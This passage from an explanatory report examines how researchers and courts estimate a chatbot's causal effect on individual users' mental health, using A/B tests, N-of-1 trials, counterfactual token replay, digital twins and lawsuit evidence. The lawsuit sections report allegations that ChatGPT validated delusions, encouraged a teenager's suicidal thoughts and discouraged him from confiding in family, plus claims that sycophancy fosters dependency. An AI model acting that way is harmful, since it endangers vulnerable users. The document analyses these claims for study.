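ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have been well without ChatGPT, because people also develop psychosis and mania without using a chatbot. It is also not very exact, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably when conditions are this rare. Suppose 2 in 10,000 users really are in such a state, and a system detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5 in 10,000 of the others. It will flag almost 7 in 10,000 users, about the same as the published rate, but nearly three quarters of those flags will be false alarms.

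These rates would be much more informative as outcomes in an A/B test. False alarms would occur in both arms, so they would make a real difference harder to detect. They wouldn't normally create a false difference, though they could if one version led people to write in a way that set off more of them. Detecting a 10% rise from 0.07% would take about 2.4 million users per arm. That is impossible for most researchers, but ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

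OpenAI instead compared successive versions. It estimated that updating GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in real conversations, compared with the 15 August version. But other things could also have differed between those dates. Users may have raised different problems in autumn than in summer, and some may have left. OpenAI had also begun sending some sensitive conversations to other models. It had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would do this whichever model the user had selected, so a distressed person who chose GPT-4o might have received a reply from another model.

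The company also ran both versions on fixed sets of test conversations, which removes the differences between users and dates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of acceptable replies:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 51% | 98% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87% | 93% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 81% | 89% |

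The gains on the new tests are large partly because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older version at a disadvantage. If two equally good models each fail on a random tenth of all prompts, and testers collect the prompts that the first model failed, the first will score 0% on them and the second about 90%. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it makes the improvement look larger than it is.

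Other evidence supports the direction of the change. Clinicians who rated more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 model variants in over 50,000 conversations with simulated users. It found that newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes had difficulty with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The replies have very probably improved, but how much this has helped the people who receive them is unknown.

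### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most users' menus when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, or about 100,000 people according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of them begged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to keep it, and others tried to build their own copies.

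Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied the earlier protest using 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts. Some users wrote as if a friend had died. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about 27% of the posts showed signs of emotional attachment and 13% mentioned depending on GPT-4o for work.

These reactions show that some people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o. They can't show how common this was, because Lai studied only people who had joined a protest. They also can't show that GPT-4o created more attachment than another version would have. Its remaining users in February 2026 had kept choosing it for months after a newer model became available, so they probably differed from other users in how much they valued a warm chatbot. People could also be distressed at losing GPT-4o whether it had helped them, harmed them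 or both.

The newer models also differed from GPT-4o in several ways. Users called them "cold", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that this could refer to empathy, firmer boundaries, tone or reply length. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from a random half of its remaining users a month before the rest, it could at least have estimated the average effect of losing access, though news of the first withdrawal would have upset some users who still had the model.

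### Imitating a trial with data that already exist

When nobody has assigned people at random, researchers can try to make the groups comparable afterwards. One approach, target trial emulation, is to write down the trial they would have liked to run and follow its plan as closely as existing records allow. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) did this with three waves of a survey of American adults between June 2024 and January 2025. It compared people who used generative AI several times a week or more with people who used it less, and found no association with later symptoms of depression.

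This counts against a large average effect of frequent AI use, but less strongly than the same result from a randomised trial would, because an emulation can allow only for differences the survey recorded. Frequent users may have had better jobs, which would make AI look safer, or may have turned to it because their lives were getting worse, which would make it look more harmful. Such biases could hide a real effect. The "treatment" was any frequent use of any generative AI, so the result doesn't show whether a sycophantic version affects users differently from a formal one, and the survey ended before OpenAI released GG or HH. Perlis and colleagues add that they can't rule out harm to vulnerable people.

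Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" on Reddit, referring to the companion app Replika. They identified 3,451 such users and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. There were three comparison groups, made up of people who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who used voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who hadn't posted about AI assistants at all. The researchers matched users on their earlier characteristics and then calculated

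estimated effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, comparison users).

This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts each group's starting level. That removes any fixed difference between the groups, so it doesn't matter if Replika users were always lonelier. The method assumes that, without Replika, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

The results were mixed. Replika users' posts came to focus more on other people and expressed more grief, but they also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The assumption of equal change is doubtful here, because people may start using a companion app when their lives get worse. If someone's husband dies in March and she joins a Replika forum in April, her later posts will express more grief than her earlier ones whether or not Replika helps her. Matching on the previous year's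 posts can't remove this difference if she had little time to write about her loss before joining.

People may also have started using Replika before their first forum post, so some of the "before" posts may come from people who were already users. People who tried the app briefly and lost interest would rarely have written about "my Replika", which leaves the study with the more attached users. Finally, the study measured what people wrote, not how they felt. Someone who joins a forum where others discuss loneliness openly may start writing about loneliness they already felt.

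## Attempts to find out what the same user would have done otherwise

The evidence so far compares groups of people. Chloe used version B for a month, so nobody could observe her local counterfactual, the month she would have had with version A. Researchers have tried to estimate missing outcomes like hers by switching a person between treatments, asking the person, replaying the model, and simulating the person with another model. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing observation.

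### Switching one person back and forth

In a crossover trial, every participant gets both treatments in random order. An N-of-1 trial does this repeatedly with a single participant. Suppose the company switches Chloe between versions for eight weeks, tossing a coin each fortnight to decide which version she uses first. Every Sunday she rates how lonely she felt that week, from 0 to 10.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
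|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Loneliness | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Chloe's average is 4 with A and 6 with B, so B seems to make her two points lonelier (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4). *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) proves that this difference in averages is unbiased if, much as Holland required, the version she uses one week doesn't affect her in later weeks and her average response to each version stays stable.

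The two points are the average effect on her, taken over weeks instead of over users. They don't show how lonely she would have been with A in week 3, when she had B. *Person as Population* (2019) describes the same limit in self-tracked health data, where the effect at a single moment can't be identified even within one person.

It also takes many weeks. If Chloe's scores with a given version have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point effect with 80% probability takes about 31 weeks, split equally between the versions. Her life may well change in that time. The company can check whether her scores with the same version drift, but Piccininni and colleagues warn that this check can easily miss a violation.

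The harder condition to meet is that effects fade between periods. Nobody knows how long attachment to a chatbot takes to fade. The condition is easy to defend for some other treatments, such as alcohol. *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) analyses trials of whether alcohol triggers atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It allows the effect of a drink to last one extra day, because the body usually clears alcohol within 12 hours.

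Now suppose the company measures dependence instead of loneliness. Chloe starts at 3, each week with B adds a point that stays, and A changes nothing. Four weeks of B would take her to 7 and four weeks of A would leave her at 3, a difference of four points. Here is what a four-week trial would record:

| Week | Version | Dependence at end of week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 4 | +1 |
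| 3 | B | 5 | +1 |
| 4 | A | 5 | 0 |

Her average is 4 with A and 4.5 with B, so the trial's estimate of the effect is half a point. Randomising the order doesn't help, because the dependence that B created counts against A in every later week. The six possible orders of two weeks with each version give estimates from −0.5 to +1.5, averaging 0.5.

A possible remedy is to analyse changes, as in the last column, instead of levels. Piccininni and colleagues show that a trial can sometimes recover lasting effects if the schedule includes each version at least twice in a row and the analyst models how each period depends on the one before. For Chloe, the analyst would add up four weekly rises of one point and get the right answer. But this assumes that a fourth consecutive week of B would affect her as the first did, although she never had more than two in a row. It also assumes that a week of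 A after B has the same effect as it would on someone with the same score who had never used B.

Learning and changed beliefs persist too. More than a third of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured remained after a month, so a week's break between versions would not remove it. Some effects are permanent. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of two vaccines that each confer lifelong immunity. Once someone has had the first, a trial can't show what the second would have done for them. Similarly, if B persuades Chloe to cut off her sister for good, the following week with A can't show how A would have affected her while they were still in contact. If a user dies during the first period, there is no second period to compare with it.

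The method therefore suits passing outcomes, such as how a conversation leaves someone feeling that evening, much better than it suits dependence.

### Asking the person

Chloe could say whether she would have been better off with A, but researchers have rarely been able to check answers like this against an experiment. The best-known check comes from a software development trial that the research organisation METR ran early in 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. Each programmer therefore worked under both conditions, and using AI on one task probably had little effect on how long the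 next one took without it.

| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. The developers had weeks of experience with both conditions, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. Forecasts by experts in economics and machine learning were further off.

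The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would be long. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They could also report how long they had spent, and the trial relied on those records. But they could not tell how the same work would have gone under the other condition.

The trial compares the developers' average belief with the average effect, which limits what it can show about one person, such as Chloe. With about 15 tasks per developer, it can't reliably show which of them misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, and a few may really have been faster with AI.

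The slowdown result is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second trial with newer tools, in which tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among returning developers (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable too and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The same problem would affect a trial that switched users between chatbots, since the people most attached to B would be the least willing to give it up for a week.

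METR (2025) wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown, and that finding doesn't depend on whether today's tools save time. Later self-reports have also varied with the question. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer about speed was 3 times. Two of the questions about value were meant to produce equivalent answers but didn't. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people using the same measure.

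One study of 16 developers can't show how well people judge a chatbot's effect on their loneliness or dependence. But there is little reason to expect people to do better than the developers did, who had recorded the hours they were estimating and had tried both conditions. Chloe would be estimating a feeling and may never have used A. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial of personalised chatbots, people whose chatbot had memory increasingly revealed personal information but did not report disclosing more.

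Chloe's account is still useful for what she knows directly. She can say that she had been about to phone her sister when she opened the chatbot instead, or that she had stopped going to her choir before she used it. These are reports of events, which other people or records can sometimes confirm. But she is again guessing if she says what would have followed from the phone call.

### Replaying the model

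A developer can reconstruct the chatbot's side of a conversation far more exactly than Chloe can reconstruct hers. Software called a sampler picks each token (a word or part of a word) in the chatbot's replies at random, according to the model's probabilities. The sampler's randomness comes from a random number generator, whose state the developer can save and reuse.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use this to work out what a model would have written if part of the text had been different. Their sampler gives each token a random number, called noise, and picks the token with the highest value of

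logarithm of its probability + noise.

To produce the counterfactual text, they change the input, let the model calculate new probabilities and add the same noise as before. The method also works between two model versions that share a vocabulary. Suppose that B's reply to Chloe could begin with "sorry" or "why", and that the noise was 0.30 for "sorry" and 0.50 for "why":

| Token | Probability under B | Total under B | Probability under A | Total under A |
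|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 0.6 | −0.21 | 0.4 | −0.62 |
| "why" | 0.4 | −0.42 | 0.6 | −0.01 |

Version B began its reply with "sorry", but version A would have begun with "why" given the same noise. Reusing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, is not enough to keep the noise the same at each position in the reply. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the random numbers no longer line up if the altered input has a different number of tokens, so they store the generator's state at every step. If nobody stored the state, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer noise that is consistent with the text, though many other values would also be consistent with it.

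The answer also depends on how the sampler works. With the sampler above, A would have begun with "why" in a third of the cases where B began with "sorry". Drawing fresh noise for each version would leave each version's probabilities unchanged, but the share would be 60%. Chatzi and colleagues note that the probabilities alone therefore don't identify the counterfactual text. This is the same problem as pairing users' scores, but for a single word. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replay with a sampler like theirs always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose. Here, given that B began with "sorry", the probability that A would have done so rises from 40% to 67%.

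For a chatbot, though, the developer can settle the matter, because it chose the sampler and knows how it works. Nobody has access to the equivalent mechanism in Chloe. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, show what full access would allow. They placed trained AI agents in simple computer-generated mazes, where both the agent and its surroundings were programs running from a known seed. They could rewind an episode to any step, change one thing and run a new branch to the end. In a real conversation, only the chatbot's side can be re-run this way.

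The recorded user messages soon stop making sense. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer whose recorded answer was "that one". If the new version lists its suggestions in a different order, "that one" refers to a different suggestion.

A replay can still show exactly what one version would have written if it had taken over the other's conversation at a given point. If Chloe mentioned self-harm in her third week with B, the company could check whether A would have responded with a helpline number. But the replay doesn't show what A would have written after three weeks of its own conversation with Chloe, or whether she would have called the number.

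Companies can estimate the average effect of a change from real reactions, without inventing any. Bottou and colleagues reweighted the logs of Bing's advertising system to estimate how it would have performed with altered settings. They gave more weight to pages that the altered system would have shown more often, and counted the clicks of people who had actually seen those pages. This method works only if the old system sometimes did, by chance, what the new one would do, and it can't show how a particular user would have reacted to a page they never saw.

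### Simulating the person

The remaining option is to use a language model to simulate Chloe's missing replies, which some researchers present as a way round the fundamental problem. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used GPT to simulate survey respondents, states that "we are always able to observe the same subject under any treatment state". That is true of the simulated subject, but it applies to the real person only as far as the simulated replies match those the person would have given.

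A digital twin is a language model that developers supply with information about a real person, often hundreds of their past answers, and instruct to respond as that person would. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, set out how a twin could fill the gaps in a trial's table. For someone in arm B,

estimated individual effect = observed score under B − twin's predicted score under A.

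If Chloe scored 7 with B and her twin predicts she would have scored 5 with A, the estimated effect for her is +2. Averaging these differences over everyone in the trial estimates the average effect. Arbour and colleagues show that this estimate is biased unless the predictions are right on average, and they say AI models' predictions rarely are.

Being right on average would still not be enough for Chloe. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling the predictions among people leaves the overall result unchanged while destroying all the information about individuals. Here is an example with the three users in arm B:

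| User | Score under B | True score under A | Twin's prediction for A | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Chloe | 7 | 3 | 6 | +1 | +4 |
| Elif | 3 | 6 | 5 | −2 | −3 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The twins predict the right three scores for the wrong people. Their average is perfect, and every individual effect is wrong.

### Agreement with individuals

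Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then put the questions from 19 new studies to the same people and their twins. The studies involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
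|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so being one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 0.83. The figure of 0.748 is only slightly above the 0.734 that a model gets with no information about the person. The correlation is more informative, because it measures how well the twins' predictions distinguish people who answer high from people who answer low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

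Earlier results had looked much better. Wang and colleagues cite agents built from interviews with 1,052 people, which matched those people's survey answers 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But much of that kind of agreement can come from predicting how people in general answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and similarly concluded that low average error alone is not evidence of individualised behaviour.

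More information about a person doesn't reliably help, and newer models haven't solved the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis in which twins scored 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues found that newer models and richer information improved some measures without reliably reducing the number of real people a study needs.

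Digital twins do better when the new question closely resembles the old ones. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, found that twins with access to a person's past ratings of messages predicted that person's other ratings better than simpler methods did. A company with months of Chloe's conversations might predict quite well what she will type tomorrow. Her dependence after a month with a version she has never used would probably be harder to predict, because much less in the record resembles it.

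Some of the errors that Peng and colleagues found would be especially problematic here. The twins' answers matched those of their humans less closely when one answer was more socially acceptable than another, and they understated how much people used Netflix and TikTok. They also described technology as safer and less intrusive than the real people's answers did. A twin of Chloe might therefore understate her dependence on a chatbot.

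### Agreement with group averages

Averages are easier to predict, but the results are still mixed. On a typical outcome, the average for Peng and colleagues' twins was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average, about as far off as a survey of ten people would be. The company might be looking for a smaller effect, of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

A simulated trial estimates the difference between two averages, so errors that are the same in both arms cancel out. Matching people's answers closely is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting an effect right. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this using an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individuals' answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating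 the messages' effects were twice as large. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best matched individual answers, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. The models were small and already dated, so the size of the errors may not apply to current ones, but the reason for checking effects separately from individual answers still applies.

Data from real users can correct some of the error. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) simulated readers' responses in an archive of A/B tests from the website Upworthy. The raw simulation recovered only 39% of the human effect, but a correction fitted to human results closed the gap. They conclude that tests on simulated users are "correct only by assumption", whereas tests on people are "correct by design". The correction works only if the simulated response captures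 everything about the treatment that affects the real one, and the relationship between the two is the same in the new test as in the old. If B makes people attached over several weeks in a way that simulated users don't reproduce, a correction fitted to earlier versions will miss it.

Simulated users can also hold whole conversations, which would let a company continue Chloe's side after a replay departs from the recorded conversation. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, found that simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did in maths tutoring and document writing. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations underestimated AI agents' performance on hard retail tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult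 ones. They were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. In a long conversation, each wrong guess about what the user would type also changes everything that follows.

Arbour and colleagues recommend adjusting for the twins' predictions in a trial, as for any other characteristic recorded before assignment. Poor predictions then do no harm, and good ones reduce the variance of the estimated average effect by a fraction equal to the square of their correlation with the outcome. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance by 4%, which makes a trial of 2,000 people about as precise as an unadjusted trial of 2,080.

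### What a twin would have to get right

Random assignment offers an indirect check on a twin's prediction of how Chloe would have fared with A, which nobody can check directly. Suppose the company records predictions of every user's score under both versions before it assigns anyone, and every score it later observes matches its prediction. Since chance alone decided which of each user's two predictions the company could check, the unchecked ones would almost certainly be right too. The trial would then reveal individual effects. This is an extreme form of the degenerate case in Kallus's theorem.

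The check weakens quickly as predictions get worse. Even if the correlation between predicted and actual scores were 0.9 in each arm, far above anything Peng and colleagues found, 19% of the variation in scores would be unexplained. The trial would not show how the unexplained part of a user's score under A relates to the unexplained part under B, so a range of effects would still be possible for Chloe.

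## Case reports and lawsuits about particular users

When a family claims in court that a chatbot led to a death, judges and jurors have to decide what would have happened otherwise. They have no method that reveals the chatbot's effect on an individual, so they rely on evidence about that person, usually chat logs, the timing of events, medical history and testimony from people who knew the user.

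### Nearly 50 crises

In an investigation for The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

The count can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year whether or not they used a chatbot, that would be 80,000 deaths a year. Many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. Reporters looking for such cases would find some even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. The count also can't show that harm is rare, because reporters usually learn of a case only if somebody reads the conversations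 and comes forward.

Doctors can sometimes recognise a drug's side effect from a few cases if the condition is very rare among people who don't take the drug. That reasoning doesn't work for psychosis or suicidal crises in chatbot users, because neither is rare among people who don't use chatbots.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she had to take the allegations as true without testing them.

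Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Within a few months he had become withdrawn and left a school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. His parents later took away his phone. He found it after five days and exchanged affectionate messages with the character shortly before he died.

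The timing fits the claim that the app caused his decline, but a boy who is becoming withdrawn for other reasons may also spend more time with a chatbot. The therapist believed that social media was to blame, but didn't know about the app. A therapist who had known might have blamed the app instead, but still would not have seen how Sewell would have fared without it. "Without the app" is also ambiguous, because it could mean never having used it or losing access to it after ten months.

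The judge allowed claims including product liability to proceed in May 2025. The following January, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle several such lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The settlements covered Garcia's case and four others, according to ABC17 News, so no jury decided what caused Sewell's death. ABC17 News also reported that the terms were not immediately available.

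Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame. In its court filing, the company says the chatbot directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*. The company also says that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told people close to him, who he said ignored him. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the reply of the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson,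 that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

These arguments rest on different comparisons. In complaining about the missing intervention, the parents compare the ChatGPT that Adam used with a version that would have ended the conversations. OpenAI's point about his history concerns how he might have fared without ChatGPT. Both sides could be right, because Adam might have been in grave danger even if he had never used ChatGPT, and a version with a stronger safeguard might still have saved him.

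His history can also count against OpenAI. Earlier suicidal thoughts raise the risk that someone would have died anyway, but they may also make that person more susceptible to what a chatbot writes. In the invented example of isolated users, the group that did worst under version A was also the group that B made worse.

Adam's case has not reached a verdict. In February 2026 a judge coordinated it with 11 others, although his father opposed this, and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the whole group, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT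 is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules on products.

### Whether a version can cause a harm, and whether it did

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether something can cause a certain kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's harm). The petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases makes a general claim, that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". It also says that the cases involve the same product "and even version". If so, evidence about what that version can do would be relevant to all of them, but each plaintiff would still have to show that it caused a particular person's harm.

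A randomised trial can establish general causation. If a bad outcome is more common under B than under A by more than chance would explain, B must have caused it in at least one user. But a trial that finds no difference doesn't rule out general causation, because B may cause the outcome in some users and prevent it in as many others, or the harm may be too rare to detect.

According to the petition, features of ChatGPT such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and sycophancy cause psychological dependency. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial partly supports this. Relationship-seeking versions made people sadder about parting with their chatbot, but memory made little difference. The trial didn't measure psychosis or suicide, and its participants were adults.

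### From a trial to one user

Suppose an isolated user got version B and did badly. The probability of necessity is the chance that this user would have done well under version A. Wu and Mao point out that when assignment is random, this probability equals the fraction harmed divided by the share of users who do badly under B.

Let p1 be the rate of bad outcomes under the new version and p0 the rate under the old one. In these terms, the earlier bounds put the fraction harmed between the larger of 0 and p1 − p0 and the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. Dividing by p1 gives

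larger of 0 and (p1 − p0)/p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ smaller of 1 and (1 − p0)/p1.

Out of 100 isolated users, 40 do badly under B and 30 would do badly under A. At least 10 of the 40 who do badly under B would therefore have done well under A, so the lower bound is 10/40, or 25%. The upper bound is 100%, because 70 users would do well under A, and these could include all 40. In that case, the 30 who would do badly under A would all do well under B.

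The answer depends on what the court knows about the user:

| User who did badly under B | Bad outcomes under A | Bad outcomes under B | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation unknown | 10% | 9% | 0 to 100% |
| Isolated | 30% | 40% | 25% to 100% |
| Not isolated | 5% | 1.25% | 0 to 100% |

For a user known to be isolated, the second row is better evidence than the first because it covers people more like that user. The company's lawyers could still point to the first row, in which B looks safer than A. Accounting for another characteristic, such as age, might change the range again.

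The upper bound falls below 100% only if the two rates add up to more than 100%, so for an uncommon harm, trial results alone can never show that a version probably didn't cause a particular case. The lower bound is also subject to sampling error. With 400 isolated users in each arm, the 95% interval for the 25% figure would run from about 9% to 38%.

Nobody can calculate these bounds for Adam Raine, because that would require the suicide rates among teenagers like him under the version he used and under an alternative. Academic trials of chatbots are far too small to measure those rates. The bounds are also valid only if the person resembles the trial's participants, who were assigned a version at random, whereas Adam chose to use ChatGPT.

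### When the risk doubles

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. In cases about drugs and toxic substances, some American courts have turned this into a rule of thumb that an exposure probably caused a person's illness if it more than doubles the risk. The rule follows from the lower bound, which can also be written as

(p1 − p0)/p1 = 1 − 1/(p1/p0).

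The probability of necessity is at least 50% if the new version doubles the risk (p1/p0 = 2) and at least 67% if it triples the risk.

A version can be the probable cause of a user's bad outcome even if it less than doubles the risk. For isolated users, B multiplies the risk by only 1.33, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 25%. But suppose that, out of 100 isolated users, B harms 25 and helps 15, while another 15 do badly with either version. Then 40 do badly under B and 30 under A, as in the trial. Of the 40 who do badly under B, 25 would have done well under A, so the probability of necessity is 62.5%, and B would be the likely cause of an isolated user's bad outcome.

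The lower bound equals the probability of necessity only if B spares nobody a bad outcome. Hashimoto and colleagues credit Pearl and Tian with showing that trial data determine the probability under that condition. A court that rejects a claim because the risk has not doubled in effect assumes that the condition holds. That may be reasonable for a poison that helps nobody, but it is much less reasonable for a chatbot, which may comfort one lonely person and make another more withdrawn.

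Counting outcomes up to a fixed date can also hide harm. If B brings on a crisis in the first week that would have happened in the fourth week under A, a four-week trial records a crisis either way. But because of B, that person has lost three weeks of health, or perhaps the chance to get help in time.

The rule also requires a risk ratio that measures cause and effect, which a simple comparison of heavy and light users can't provide.

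### What chat logs add

Chat logs can show differences between isolated users that a trial's rate for the whole group doesn't. A log records what the chatbot and the user wrote, and in what order, so it can establish facts that family members could only guess at, such as whether the chatbot suggested a helpline or urged the user to keep a secret.

The order of messages and events matters because a message can't have caused something that had already happened. If a user had firmly decided to do something before the chatbot first mentioned it, the chatbot didn't give them the idea, though it may have removed their last doubts. If the user was making plans for the summer until a particular conversation and then stopped, that conversation becomes a more likely cause.

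Who first raised existential ideas is in dispute in the lawsuit that Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, brought over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced these ideas unprompted, which a complete log could confirm or refute. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The number suggests that the conversations kept returning to the theme, but only the messages can show who kept bringing it up.

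OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show what else ChatGPT wrote to Adam between those messages, or whether he still paid attention to them by the end.

Even a complete log leaves out what the user did away from the screen and how they understood the chatbot's words. Replaying Adam's conversations with another version wouldn't show whether a different reply would have led him to speak to his parents.

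Testimony can help to fill this gap, but it often includes guesses about what would have happened. Habib said that if his son had known there was a risk, "he wouldn't have touched it". This compares the ChatGPT that Mathias used with the same chatbot plus a warning, which is the relevant comparison if the complaint is that OpenAI failed to warn people. Habib's knowledge of his son is evidence about how Mathias would have reacted, but the warning and the reaction are both hypothetical.

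### Foreseeable harm, defective design and safety claims

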